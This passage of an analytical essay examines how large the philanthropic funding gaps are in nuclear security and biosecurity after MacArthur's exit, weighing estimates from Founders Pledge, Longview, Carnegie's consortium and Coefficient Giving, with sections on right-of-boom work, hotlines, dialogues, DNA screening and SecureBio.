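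Forecasters arrived at nearly the same number for 2025, with a median of $17.6 million on Metaculus' *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022). Only six people had made a forecast, and the middle half of the prediction ran from $7.1 million to $39 million, so this is weak support for that number. Still, it suggests that the "about $30 million" in Founders Pledge's summary could be well above what the field had after MacArthur's grants ran out.

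### From $5 million to $20 million

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) contains the most explicit estimate of the gap. Alexandra Toma was executive director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations that supplies data for the funding map, but she wrote the study in a personal capacity. MacArthur had given an average of $15 million a year, and its final grants would supply about $10 million a year until 2023. Longview expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore estimated that total funding would hold roughly steady until the end of 2023 and then settle at $42 million a year, about $5 million below its old level of $47 million.

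Founders Pledge had itself roughly estimated the shortfall at over $7 million before recommending the grant that paid for Toma's study. That estimate also took Longview's arrival into account.

Both estimates depended on Longview's funding, and Longview had promised less than Toma assumed. Longview announced grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially". It set no fixed budget and made the sum conditional on the programme's two leaders finding or creating enough good projects. Toma treated that maximum as yearly funding. If Toma had instead assumed that Longview would spread the $10 million over two years, the same calculation would have given a gap of $10 million a year, twice Toma's figure.

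By 2023 Founders Pledge no longer counted on Longview's money and again put the gap at the full $15 million. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, later described a fall in funding from $50 million to $30 million. Each number is a fair rounding of Founders Pledge's, but rounding one up and the other down increased the apparent loss by a third, from $15 million to $20 million.

### Money that never came

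According to Todd, the FTX Future Fund was going to fill the gap with about $10 million a year. Founders Pledge found archived pages of the Future Fund's website showing that one of the fund's largest grants was partly for nuclear grantmaking. Longview had meanwhile hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie Corporation of New York's nuclear grants programme, the second largest of its kind, and later hired Matthew Gentzel. The Future Fund's $10 million and Longview's $10 million were probably the same money counted at two stages, so adding them together would overstate what the field lost when FTX collapsed.

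By the time Longview announced the programme, it had committed one nuclear grant of $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank in Washington. In December 2022, Longview added to the announcement that the programme's budget was now undecided and that it was looking for new funders.

Coefficient Giving was the obvious candidate to step in. In April 2022 it had granted $500,000 over two years to support Robichaud's work, according to its page *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*. That was nearly all of the approximately $505,000 it spent on nuclear risk that year. Forecasters had expected $1.83 million in answer to a question by havlickova.blanka (2021), *What will be the total size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants*. According to Todd, Coefficient then raised its funding bar, concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity, and did not step in.

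Because of that decision, Coefficient is unlikely to fund a nuclear project that another donor turns down, so a donation to nuclear security is more likely to make a difference than one in a field where Coefficient is active. But the decision is also some evidence against donating there, since Coefficient knew about the opportunity, had plenty of money, and preferred other things. Todd thought Coefficient was not obviously making a mistake, and was unsure that nuclear work was a better use of money than AI safety or biosecurity.

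Longview's programme had around $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Todd proposed that a group of smaller donors raise this to $3 million a year or more, so that Robichaud and Gentzel could fund the best of the work MacArthur had abandoned and look for projects that nobody had funded. Three million dollars is six times what they had and a fifth of what MacArthur had been giving. Unlike the other estimates, it concerns how much two experienced grantmakers could place well, whereas the $15 million is the income the field lost. Todd had not examined particular grants and advised interested donors to ask Robichaud what the next ones would be, so the $3 million is best read as a sensible size for a small programme rather than a calculation of room for more funding.

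### Was all of it worth replacing?

Toma was sure that much of MacArthur's money had been valuable, and predicted with "very high confidence" a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. MacArthur's exit had wide effects. Its nuclear programme had paid $130.2 million to 94 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, and Toma's map of the field shows a cluster of grantees with few other large funders.

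Toma also thought that some organisations should close. Out of habit, loyalty or pride, a funder can keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years, giving it enough money to survive but too little to do its job well. Replacing every MacArthur grant would preserve those groups along with the good ones. Toma also left open the question of how well existing organisations could absorb a large amount of new money. Although the study is often cited for its $5 million figure, Toma considered the exact size of MacArthur's gap less important than the field's general shortage of money.

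Founders Pledge was undecided about the funding gap in 2022. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use in the future, had asked it whether MacArthur's exit had created anything worth funding. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* reports that giving $1,500 to $2,000 directly to a nuclear organisation would have had a "mostly symbolic" value, so the fund paid $2,000 for Toma's analysis instead. It doesn't follow that a gift of $1 million would also be symbolic. More seriously, the article reports that the fund's management committee had no strong view on whether donors concerned with the long-term future should fill the shortfall. Founders Pledge also noted that if MacArthur's exit endangered no important projects, the $7 million could go to something else.

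SoGive, a group that researches charities for donors, had looked into the question earlier. It was keen on nuclear work for reasons like Todd's and spoke to several experts. Most said donors had a great opportunity to fill the gaps MacArthur left, which SoGive found unsurprising because many of the experts worked at organisations that relied on philanthropic grants. A minority thought that MacArthur had spent a great deal for too little effect and had been right to leave the field. They thought some destruction would be healthy because it would make space for new ideas, though the field might lose good people.

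The minority's evidence concerns only one part of MacArthur's nuclear work, a large bet in its last years of nuclear funding on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Outside evaluators found no clear path from that strategy to the results the foundation wanted, but they warned against treating this as a judgement on the wider nuclear field. A donor could accept their finding and still want to replace MacArthur's general support for think tanks and universities.

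Some evidence also suggests that the grantees coped. A summary of the evaluation of MacArthur's final grants, published by the MacArthur Foundation, reports that many of the field's core organisations made progress on their funding and on concerns about financial instability. MacArthur had an interest in its exit going well, and the evaluation covers 2021 to 2024, when its last grants were still funding some of the organisations' work. The finding counts against a sudden collapse, but the evaluation would not show a slow loss of staff after 2024.

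### An open call as a test of demand

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million for the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which began in April 2025. Carnegie (now the Andrew Carnegie Foundation) was by then the field's largest private funder and would provide up to $4 million over two years. The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on this as the moment the field revived (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

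The consortium is a small replacement for MacArthur. Its launch money was for two years, or $5.1 million a year, and $2 million a year of that came from Carnegie, which had been in the field since 1983. The remaining $3.1 million a year is about a fifth of MacArthur's annual average. The amount of new money is smaller still, because Longview and Founders Pledge were already making nuclear grants.

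The first grant round of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers gives an indication of how much work is waiting for money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited requests of $50,000 to $750,000 over two years. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winning projects, about 2.4% of the nearly 500 applications. They received $5.44 million, which was 8% of the $68 million in proposals that Longview Philanthropy called promising.

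The 8% figure reflects real demand for funding. Since no applicant was supposed to ask for more than $750,000, the $68 million must represent at least 90 proposals, each from people prepared to do the work and able to persuade a specialist funder that it looked good. That many would have been hard to find if MacArthur's exit had emptied the field of experts. Toma's worry about whether the field can absorb new money also looks less pressing, at least for a few million dollars.

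But the other 92% is a poor estimate of the gap. The members had set the budget before they saw any proposals, so the funded share depends heavily on how many people applied. If the call had reached twice as many equally good applicants, the share would have dropped to 4%, even though the field's needs were the same. Longview's figure also appears on a donation page for its nuclear fund.

Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, explain that Carnegie circulates proposals to the consortium's members and each member decides for itself which to fund, with the possibility of matching funds. A rejected proposal therefore failed to persuade any of several funders, which is a worse result than failing to win a majority on a committee. The members also spent only a little over half of the $10.2 million in the first round. They were right to keep some for later calls, but they still rejected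 the thirteenth-best proposal when they had money available. Either it was clearly weaker than the twelfth, or they expected a better one in the next round.

To estimate the gap from the unfunded proposals, a donor would have to know what share of them is good enough to fund. About $62.6 million went unfunded, or roughly $31 million a year, since the projects could run for two years. If a tenth of that by value were good enough, the gap would be about $3 million a year, close to Todd's proposal. If a quarter were, it would be about $8 million. Half would have to be good enough for the gap to match the $15 million a year that MacArthur used to give.

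The call also measured demand only for project funding. Toma valued MacArthur's grants because they were large, lasted several years and were mostly flexible. The consortium's second call caps indirect costs at 15%, so an organisation that lost a flexible grant can apply for project funding and still be unable to pay its director. The $68 million could therefore overstate the cost of fundable projects while leaving out much of the support that MacArthur's former grantees lost.

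Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists 20 grants, eight of which are its contributions to consortium projects. Those eight total just under $3 million, or 55% of the first round. Founders Pledge is named as a supporter of one project, run by the mediation charity Inter Mediate. According to the announcements, that project received $440,000, including $400,000 from Carnegie, which implies that Founders Pledge gave $40,000. This is a small share of a round that left much promising work unfunded, though Founders Pledge can also make nuclear grants outside the consortium.

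The same announcements give a lower bound on recent giving. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) covers seven more awards. Adding the $8.2 million and the roughly $2.5 million from the consortium's other funders brings the total announced between October 2025 and January 2026 to nearly $14 million, some of it for use over two years. This total excludes grants that other foundations made on their own. It is consistent with both the forecasters' $17.6 million for a whole year and a figure closer to $30 million.

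A second round is under way. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) set a deadline of 29 May, with final decisions expected in late autumn or winter 2026. The consortium had announced no awards by early December. The total requested in this round will not be directly comparable with the first round's $68 million, because applicants could now ask for up to $1 million over three years. A project that requested the maximum in both rounds would add a third more to the second total, even though its annual cost would have fallen from $375,000 to about $333,000.

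## Which nuclear work do advisors say lacks money?

Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy agree that nuclear security needs more money, but they differ over which projects should get it first. Founders Pledge has made a detailed public case for "right-of-boom" work, which aims to limit the damage after a nuclear weapon is used, and also recommends crisis hotlines and unofficial dialogues. Longview funds dialogues too, but its main research priorities are arms control and the effect of AI and other new military technology on deterrence.

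### The argument for right-of-boom work

Right-of-boom work includes keeping a small nuclear war from escalating, negotiating its end, feeding the survivors and studying how the smoke would affect the climate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ruhl compared it to seatbelts and airbags, which protect drivers in the crashes that traffic rules don't prevent.

Founders Pledge's 2023 guide bases the case on three premises. The first is that large nuclear wars are disproportionately worse than small ones. The evidence includes the famine estimate for a war between India and Pakistan. Ruhl adds that a larger war would make severe cooling more likely, that severe cooling would make the collapse of civilisation more likely, and that the survivors might never recover or might rebuild under a totalitarian government. None of these steps is certain, and the damage must level off at some point because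 attackers run out of useful targets. Ruhl argues that donors need only distinguish roughly between a few explosions and an all-out war.

One objection is that the first explosion matters most, because it could destroy the taboo on nuclear weapons and other states might then start using them too. Ruhl looked at what happened after states broke similar norms. Limits on aerial bombing lasted only a few months into the Second World War. Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s drew air strikes from the US and its allies, and did not lead to widespread use by other states. With so few cases, Ruhl concludes that a breach could either weaken or strengthen the nuclear norm.

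The next premise is that nobody knows which interventions work best, or even whether some help at all. Ruhl infers that neglected strategies deserve priority, since their best projects should still be unfunded. Ruhl also borrows the idea of robust diversification from Founders Pledge's climate research. Under this approach, donors should combine strategies that are unlikely to fail together and favour those that still help if events go badly. Work on ending a nuclear war fits this advice because it becomes useful when prevention has failed. The last premise is that funders have neglected such work.

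The claim about large wars supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Let *P* be the yearly probability that someone uses a nuclear weapon, *Q* the probability that the war then becomes all-out, and *D* the number of deaths in an all-out war. Expected deaths from all-out war are then:

*P* × *Q* × *D*

Halving *P* saves as many lives as halving *Q*, because every all-out nuclear war begins with a first use. The scale of the largest wars is therefore a reason to work on both. Right-of-boom work deserves priority only if additional money can lower *Q* more easily than *P*, and the main evidence for that is that right-of-boom work is neglected.

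### What the past grants paid for

Ruhl's estimate that right-of-boom work received at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy comes from a list of 18 grants made between 2015 and 2020. They add up to about $15 million. Ruhl marked eight as clear cases and ten as doubtful, and counted them all. Sorting the list by subject shows where the money went:

| Subject | Total |
|---|---|
| Climate and other effects of nuclear war (clear cases) | $8.0 million |
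| Food production after a catastrophe (clear cases) | $3.2 million |
| Controlling escalation, and nuclear command and communications (clear cases) | $1.0 million |
| Doubtful cases on various subjects | $3.3 million |

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures paid for all the clear grants on nuclear winter's effects on climate and food, which made up about 72% of the whole list. Only two clear grants dealt with controlling a war or communicating during one: $400,000 to George Washington University and $600,000 to the Nautilus Institute. Together they made up roughly one dollar in 280 of the field's funding over six years, which averaged about $47 million a year. Adding every doubtful grant would raise the share to about one in 66. Funders had therefore neglected escalation control much more than the one-thirtieth figure suggests.

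Founders Pledge suggests that this neglect could make right-of-boom grants at least 30 times as effective as other nuclear grants. That estimate holds if the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, and if both kinds of work would be equally productive with equal funding. If right-of-boom work were only a tenth as productive, the multiple would fall to three.

Some reasons for the neglect have nothing to do with how much the work could achieve. Acton told Ruhl that people on the left avoid the subject because evidence that leaders can control a nuclear war might justify new low-yield weapons, and that people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. But some funders may doubt that a think tank can influence a nuclear war once it has started, when a few leaders are making decisions under extreme pressure. Ruhl replies that nobody knows how hard it is to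 limit such a war. That uncertainty is a good reason to fund some research, but it does little to support the expectation of a 30-fold return.

### Could planning for a limited war make war more likely?

Another reason to avoid this work is that it may be dangerous. Leaders who believe they could win a limited nuclear war, or that their population could survive one, may be more willing to start one. Founders Pledge calls this concern valid but replies that wars can begin through accident or miscalculation, and that civil defence might discourage an attacker by making the effects of a strike harder to predict. It also thinks research on escalation could help establish how serious the danger is.

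Ruhl also argues in the guide that even complete nuclear disarmament could do harm, because states that gave up nuclear weapons might turn to biological weapons as a deterrent. A stolen sample of an engineered pathogen could infect the whole world, while a stolen warhead could destroy part of a city. Ruhl notes that the US, Britain and France lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear programmes grew, which suggests that governments treat the two as partial substitutes.

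The point about disarmament is a weak defence of right-of-boom work. A donor who worries about planning for limited war could fund preventive work other than disarmament, and much of it, such as arms control or better communication between rivals, would leave states with their nuclear deterrents. The historical evidence is also thin, because we can infer little from three allied governments that preferred nuclear weapons to biological ones about whether others would make the opposite choice.

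The reply about accidents is stronger. Suppose that right-of-boom work lowers *Q* by 10% but raises *P* by 5% because it makes leaders a little bolder. Expected deaths from all-out war still fall by 5.5%, since 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. They would rise only if *P* went up by more than about 11%. The threshold for total deaths is somewhat lower, because a higher *P* also means more deaths in limited wars. These percentages are invented and the true effects are unknown, so the objection is still serious but not decisive.

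The danger also depends on the project. A channel for negotiating a ceasefire gives a leader little reason to start a war. But Founders Pledge also proposes research on "winter-safe deterrence", meaning research on whether different warhead yields, burst heights or targets could produce less smoke and still deter an attack. Leaders might be more willing to use such weapons because the risk of global famine would be smaller. Donors who share this worry could fund research on ending wars but not research on making the weapons less destructive.

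### What Founders Pledge would buy

The guide's highest-priority recommendation is a research project on deterrence among three large nuclear powers, covering the periods both before and after a nuclear weapon is first used. China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 500 by 2023. James Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist who reviewed the guide, explains that forces large enough to deter one rival might not deter two that attacked together.

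Founders Pledge estimated that one institution could run a good small project for $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and that $1 million to $10 million a year, spread across several institutions, would have a more transformative effect. It based these figures on conversations with experts and possible grantees, and on the cost of earlier policy research. The figures are closer to an estimate of room for more funding than the one-thirtieth share is, because they describe what new money would buy. But Founders Pledge does not say how much better a $10 million programme would be than a $1 million one.

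The guide suggests an open request for proposals for right-of-boom studies but gives no budget. It also recommends studies that test conventional wisdom. Senior US defence officials, for example, widely used a set of charts on wartime deaths that turned out to have no reproducible data behind it.

Ruhl thinks the choice between kinds of nuclear work still matters, especially for smaller donors, even if the whole field is now short of money. For donors who disagree with the guide's conclusions, Ruhl suggests general-purpose organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative or Ploughshares Fund.

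### Hotlines

If a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, the leaders responsible need to tell the other side quickly. The US and the Soviet Union set up a direct link after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It began as a teletype line and now works more or less like email sent by satellite.

Ruhl worries most about communication between the United States and China. In 2001 a Chinese fighter got too close to an American spy plane, which had to make an emergency landing on Hainan Island. American leaders tried repeatedly to reach their Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that a Biden administration official had described hotlines ringing endlessly in empty rooms in China. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen military channels, but Ruhl wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024 that progress had been slow.

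Ruhl proposes that donors pay for a study of Chinese attitudes to these systems and for dialogues about using them. Neither should cost much by the standards of the field, but Ruhl gives no figure for the shortfall. The equipment exists, and the main obstacle is that Chinese officials don't answer. Donors can fund research into why, but a larger budget would not necessarily persuade them to answer.

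### Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues

Unofficial talks can convey a warning when official channels fail. A former US policymaker told Ruhl that in 2020 Chinese officials used such talks to signal that they feared an imminent American attack. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them.

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes seven ways dialogues might reduce risk. Ruhl thinks the strongest is that they can draw several governments' attention to a neglected problem at once, including in China, where foreign donors may be unable to fund policy groups directly. Dialogues can also produce technical ideas. At the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, participants proposed sealed seismic detectors to spot secret nuclear tests without sending in inspectors. Negotiators did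 not use the detectors, but the proposal helped restart the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Wider evidence is scarce. One statistical study found that official mediation was about 20% more effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Ruhl gives this little weight because conflicts that attract both kinds of talks may differ from others in other ways. Dialogues also carry risks, since participants can spread disinformation and a badly run meeting can disrupt official diplomacy.

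Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* says that programmes involving the US receive $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropists combined, and that Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders. It does not explain how it arrived at this range, list any grants, name a year, or say whether the range includes dialogues that form part of a larger research project.

Founders Pledge's spending allows a rough check of this range. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists six grants for strengthening diplomatic channels, worth about $930,000 in total. If the total for the field were $1 million, Founders Pledge would have supplied nearly all of it, which is unlikely if it is one of several large funders. If the total were $4 million, its share would be 23%. The upper part of the range therefore looks more plausible, at least for 2025. However, four of the six grants were for talks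 mainly about AI. The two nuclear grants came to only about $290,000, so the amount available for nuclear dialogues could be much smaller than the total for the field.

Founders Pledge says a dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. At that price, the field's $1 million to $4 million could pay for three to 40 sessions a year. Ruhl's list of open questions includes how many dialogues would be enough.

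The clearest evidence of a funding gap comes from one set of talks between the US and China. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* reports that the two countries' only bilateral dialogue on strategic nuclear issues was close to collapse for lack of money. Founders Pledge recommended $200,000 in 2023 for the organiser, the research institute Pacific Forum, and the talks resumed. Reuters later reported that Chinese delegates had said their country would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan, though Ruhl warns against taking such assurances at face value.

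More dialogues may not always be the best use of money. Ruhl found that organisers coordinated only occasionally, which made it harder to compare what participants had told them. Founders Pledge helped to create a conclave at the US National Academy of Sciences to fix this. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes it as a forum where organisers of talks between great powers meet twice a year.

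### Longview's priorities

Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* also starts with the United States, Russia and China. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, and no successor was under negotiation. China is adding about 100 warheads a year. Longview's nuclear programme funds research on what arms control could look like without the treaty and how to persuade reluctant governments to negotiate. The programme has four full-time grantmakers and has made more than 50 grants.

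Its other main subject is new military technology. Longview wants research on how AI-enabled targeting, weapons in space and advanced missile defence affect deterrence, command systems and the risk of escalation. Longview's training of experts for government fits a point in Gentzel's review of Ruhl's guide. Gentzel agreed that prevention is less neglected within the field, but said that people with rare expertise could still make progress on it from positions of influence.

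Longview wants researchers to have practical proposals ready before a political opening arrives. Both advisors cite the programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar created to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. As the Soviet Union collapsed, Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for a Harvard report on who would control its arsenal. The senators were already considering legislation, and the report probably helped them move faster.

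Founders Pledge uses this case to estimate the value of influencing governments. It supposes that philanthropists spent $10 million and deserve 10% of the credit for $5 billion of government spending. Their share is $500 million, or $50 for every dollar they gave. The 10% is a guess, and the case is one of the field's best-known successes. A donor should expect much less from a typical policy report, since most never get such an opportunity to influence government spending.

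Longview puts philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction at about $45 million a year, and says that less than half goes to the work most relevant to catastrophe. That would leave under $22.5 million, but Longview does not explain how it sorted the grants. Longview's category of relevant work is also far wider than Ruhl's, since it includes preventing a war between great powers. Longview lists controlling escalation and ending conflicts only among "other areas we consider", alongside topics such as relations between NATO and Russia.

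### Where the priorities meet

Two grants illustrate Founders Pledge's emphasis. The larger provided $2.504 million to launch "Averting Armageddon", a project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Endowment is a think tank, separate from the Carnegie foundation that co-leads the nuclear consortium. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* dates the grant to January 2024 and says that outside philanthropists paid it on the fund managers' advice. Part of the money went to talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts, so the project combines research with dialogue, which would also fit Longview's strategy.

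The second grant, for work on ending a nuclear war, gave $400,000 to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says the grant paid for experts to explore how enemies could negotiate peace after nuclear attacks on civilians. Including AEI follows the guide's advice to involve conservative institutions that might influence a Republican administration. The grant made up more than half of the roughly $690,000 that the fund gave to clearly nuclear projects in 2025, though the same work would be a secondary interest under Longview's strategy.

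Longview and Founders Pledge differ only in emphasis. A Longview-managed fund for small donors gave the Carnegie Endowment $52,000 in 2023 for workshops on the most dangerous routes to nuclear escalation, according to Giving What We Can's *Grant to the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment*. In October 2026, Founders Pledge granted $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk and $80,000 for exercises on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear use. Both grants would fit easily within Longview's programme on new technology.

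These grants also make Ruhl's count of past funding out of date. The $400,000 for CNS and AEI equals 40% of the total for grants that were clearly on escalation and communications from 2015 to 2020. Some of the experts behind the argument also worked for organisations that later benefited from it. Acton co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme, and Jeffrey Lewis, who leads the CNS side of the war-termination project, had reviewed Ruhl's earlier paper on right-of-boom funding. Such overlaps make independent checks on the claimed funding gap more valuable, though they are hard to avoid in a small field.

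In December 2025, research on ending a nuclear war seems to have been shorter of developed proposals than of money. Founders Pledge worked with Lewis to develop the proposal for this project, and warns in its summary of the guide that donors will often have to help organisations design new work on worst-case scenarios. The Founders Pledge fund gave away $1.68 million in 2025 and still had $7.46 million available that December, enough for 18 more grants of $400,000. However, the fund also covers AI and biosecurity, and its managers planned to spend most of the balance over the following quarters.

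## What gaps do advisors see in biosecurity, and how large are they?

Biosecurity receives far more money than nuclear security, so advisors who call it underfunded have to argue that most of the money goes to the wrong work. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors that Ruhl wrote for Founders Pledge in 2023, makes this argument most fully. Founders Pledge estimates that less than 2% of the billions of dollars governments spend on health security (preparing for and responding to outbreaks) is relevant to preventing a catastrophic or extinction-level event.

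Ruhl's reasoning is similar to that in the nuclear guide. The worst pandemics do more harm than many smaller ones combined, and engineered pandemics could be worse than any natural one. Yet governments and traditional foundations spend most of their pandemic funding on milder, more familiar pandemics.

An analyst working under contract for Coefficient Giving estimated in *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* (2024) that the US government spent $24.3 billion on biosecurity in 2023. The analyst had first used $88.2 billion, until a reader pointed out that this was a five-year budget request. If the 2% limit applies to the corrected figure, up to $486 million of that spending was relevant to the worst cases, more than ten times what the analyst thought philanthropists were giving for the same purpose. Moving one more percentage point of the US biosecurity budget to the worst cases would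 add $243 million a year, which helps explain why Ruhl advises donors to fund advocacy aimed at governments.

### What officials told Ruhl

Ruhl interviewed several people who had worked on pandemic policy, and all of them thought society was unprepared for the next pandemic. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND and used to lead White House policy on technology and national security, said policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were sick of funding pandemic preparedness. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, saw the same fatigue and even less interest in preparing for anything bigger than COVID-19. A former senior official said the work would not get funded without philanthropists. Ruhl thinks many traditional foundations had also tired of funding it, and the collapse of FTX had just removed millions more dollars.

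These people are good sources on what governments were willing to fund in 2023. Their evidence helps estimate *F*, the money a field can already expect, but is much less useful for estimating what another dollar from a donor would achieve. Some also had an interest in the answer. For example, Founders Pledge had recommended Inglesby's centre to donors since May 2022, according to its *Research database*.

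Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* names the two outside experts who reviewed the guide as Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving and Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving, another philanthropic organisation. The 2024 analyst estimated that Coefficient was giving about $30 million a year to biosecurity and Effective Giving about $10 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Founders Pledge together added less than $3 million. The reviewers therefore worked for the two funders that supplied about 94% of this group's money, which made them unusually well informed about where it went but also means they had already decided that this kind of work deserved large grants.

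Snyder-Beattie and Monrad also gave feedback on the 2024 analysis. Ruhl joined Coefficient's biosecurity team in June 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, and Snyder-Beattie is now that team's managing director. Agreement between Founders Pledge and Coefficient about what lacks funding is therefore weak evidence of a gap.

### Where ordinary preparedness ends

Founders Pledge's 2% figure depends on which spending is counted as relevant to a catastrophe. Ruhl uses a definition by Johns Hopkins scholars, who describe a global catastrophic biological risk as an event that could cause sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster beyond the control of governments and companies. Because this definition classifies events by how bad they could get, it doesn't settle how to classify a grant that may help with both a bad flu season and a far worse pandemic.

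The 2024 analyst, who called drawing these boundaries "a doomed project", made a rough estimate in about 40 hours. Foundations seemed to spend around $1 billion a year on biosecurity, loosely defined, mostly on vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause disease. Given that definition, the analyst was about 70% confident that the figures were right to within a factor of two or three. Including doubt about the definition widened the range to about a factor of five.

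About $38 million of the $1 billion, or 4%, went to what the analyst called priority areas for catastrophic risks. The analyst assumed that all biosecurity money from funders with ties to effective altruism addressed the worst cases, and that no money under other headings, such as the Wellcome Trust's vaccine research, did. The 4% therefore measures who gave the money more than what the money could do.

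One reader objected that vaccine research and stronger public health systems also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The analyst accepted that this work has wide benefits but thought it would help less against deliberate misuse, where prevention may matter more.

The disagreement makes a large difference to the total. Let *C* be the money given specifically for catastrophic risks, *G* the money given for general preparedness, and *a* the fraction of general spending that is as useful against a catastrophe as the specific kind. The relevant total is then:

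*R* = *C* + *a* × *G*

The analyst's corrected figures put *C* at about $38 million. Vaccines, surveillance and treatments came to about $656 million, which can stand for *G*.

| Value of *a* | Relevant philanthropic spending |
|---|---|
| 0% | $38 million |
| 5% | $70 million |
| 10% | $103 million |
| 25% | $202 million |

Nobody has measured *a*. If it is only 10%, donors were already spending nearly three times the narrow count on the problem. Government budgets raise the same difficulty. GiveWell cites an estimate that the US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, less than 10% of it on programmes that dealt only with biosecurity. The rest also served other goals, such as scientific research or general disaster preparedness.

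Ruhl's advice makes the boundary harder to draw. The guide favours projects that would help against the whole range of pandemics, including natural ones, and that bring benefits soon enough to keep political support. A project that follows this advice will look like ordinary preparedness in a grant database.

Some of the work Ruhl recommends is easier to separate from efforts against natural outbreaks. Checks on who can buy synthetic DNA do little about such outbreaks, and hardly anyone outside effective altruism seems to have funded protective equipment for extreme pandemics. The claim that little money reaches such work is fairly reliable. The 2% figure is a much less reliable description of everything governments do, so it makes sense to look for gaps one kind of work at a time.

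### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These companies can screen sales by checking both the customer and the order, to avoid selling dangerous DNA to someone who might misuse it. In early 2024, when Ruhl summarised the case in Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*, the United States required these checks only for federally funded projects.

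Founders Pledge gave $3 million in October 2023 to launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which develops practical safeguards for the life sciences. Its first major project was a common screening tool for companies in different countries. The 2024 analyst guessed that philanthropists spent a total of $1 million to $10 million a year on screening. The launch grant therefore equaled about four months to three years of that spending.

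A lack of money was plausibly limiting work on DNA screening. A new international body needs outside funding to start, and companies that improve their checks bear the cost while the safety benefits go mostly to people who never buy DNA. The analyst thought, with barely more than 50% confidence, that companies were paying for the industry's own screening consortium, so the philanthropic total probably leaves out some spending.

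But money was not the only limit. In January 2024, staff at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on engineered pandemics, told charity researchers at SoGive that companies were not using screening enough, even though a standalone software tool for it already existed (SoGive, *Call notes with SecureBio*). A grant can pay for a better tool, but companies that see no reason to screen may ignore that one too. Laws could require them to screen, so advocacy for such laws would complement the software.

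Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for biosecurity projects that closed in May 2026, gives campaigns for enforceable screening rules in the US and the EU as an example of work Coefficient might support. A donor who wants to fund screening today will probably find Coefficient interested in the same projects. This overlap was less of a concern for a small new organisation in 2023.

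### SecureBio's AI evaluations

Founders Pledge recommended SecureBio to donors at the same time as IBBIS. SecureBio works to delay the release of a dangerous pathogen, detect it early if it is released, and defend people from infection. By 2024 it was also testing whether advanced AI models could increase biological risks, with help from AI companies and other research groups.

SecureBio's managers told SoGive that donations would add most to this AI work. It cost $700,000 every six months, and SecureBio could cover it from its general funds only until March or April 2024. This gap of $1.4 million a year is one of the few in biosecurity for which anyone has given both an amount and a date. SecureBio also said it could expand the work substantially, so the full gap was probably larger.

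SecureBio was describing its own needs, and some details made the gap less urgent than it sounds. Contractors did much of the work, so SecureBio expected it could slow the work after April and build it up again later. A shortfall would have delayed the project but probably not ended it. SecureBio also thought it could do the next round without one of the team's specialists, which would have lowered the cost.

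A gift for SecureBio's AI evaluations would also have freed money for detection or defence, because SecureBio had been paying for the evaluations from unrestricted funds. Whether that was a good result depends on the donor's opinion of SecureBio as a whole. Coefficient Giving evidently thought highly of it. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity funding for individuals* lists a general grant of $4 million to SecureBio over three years, and its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grants list includes another $3.43 million for SecureBio's detection project.

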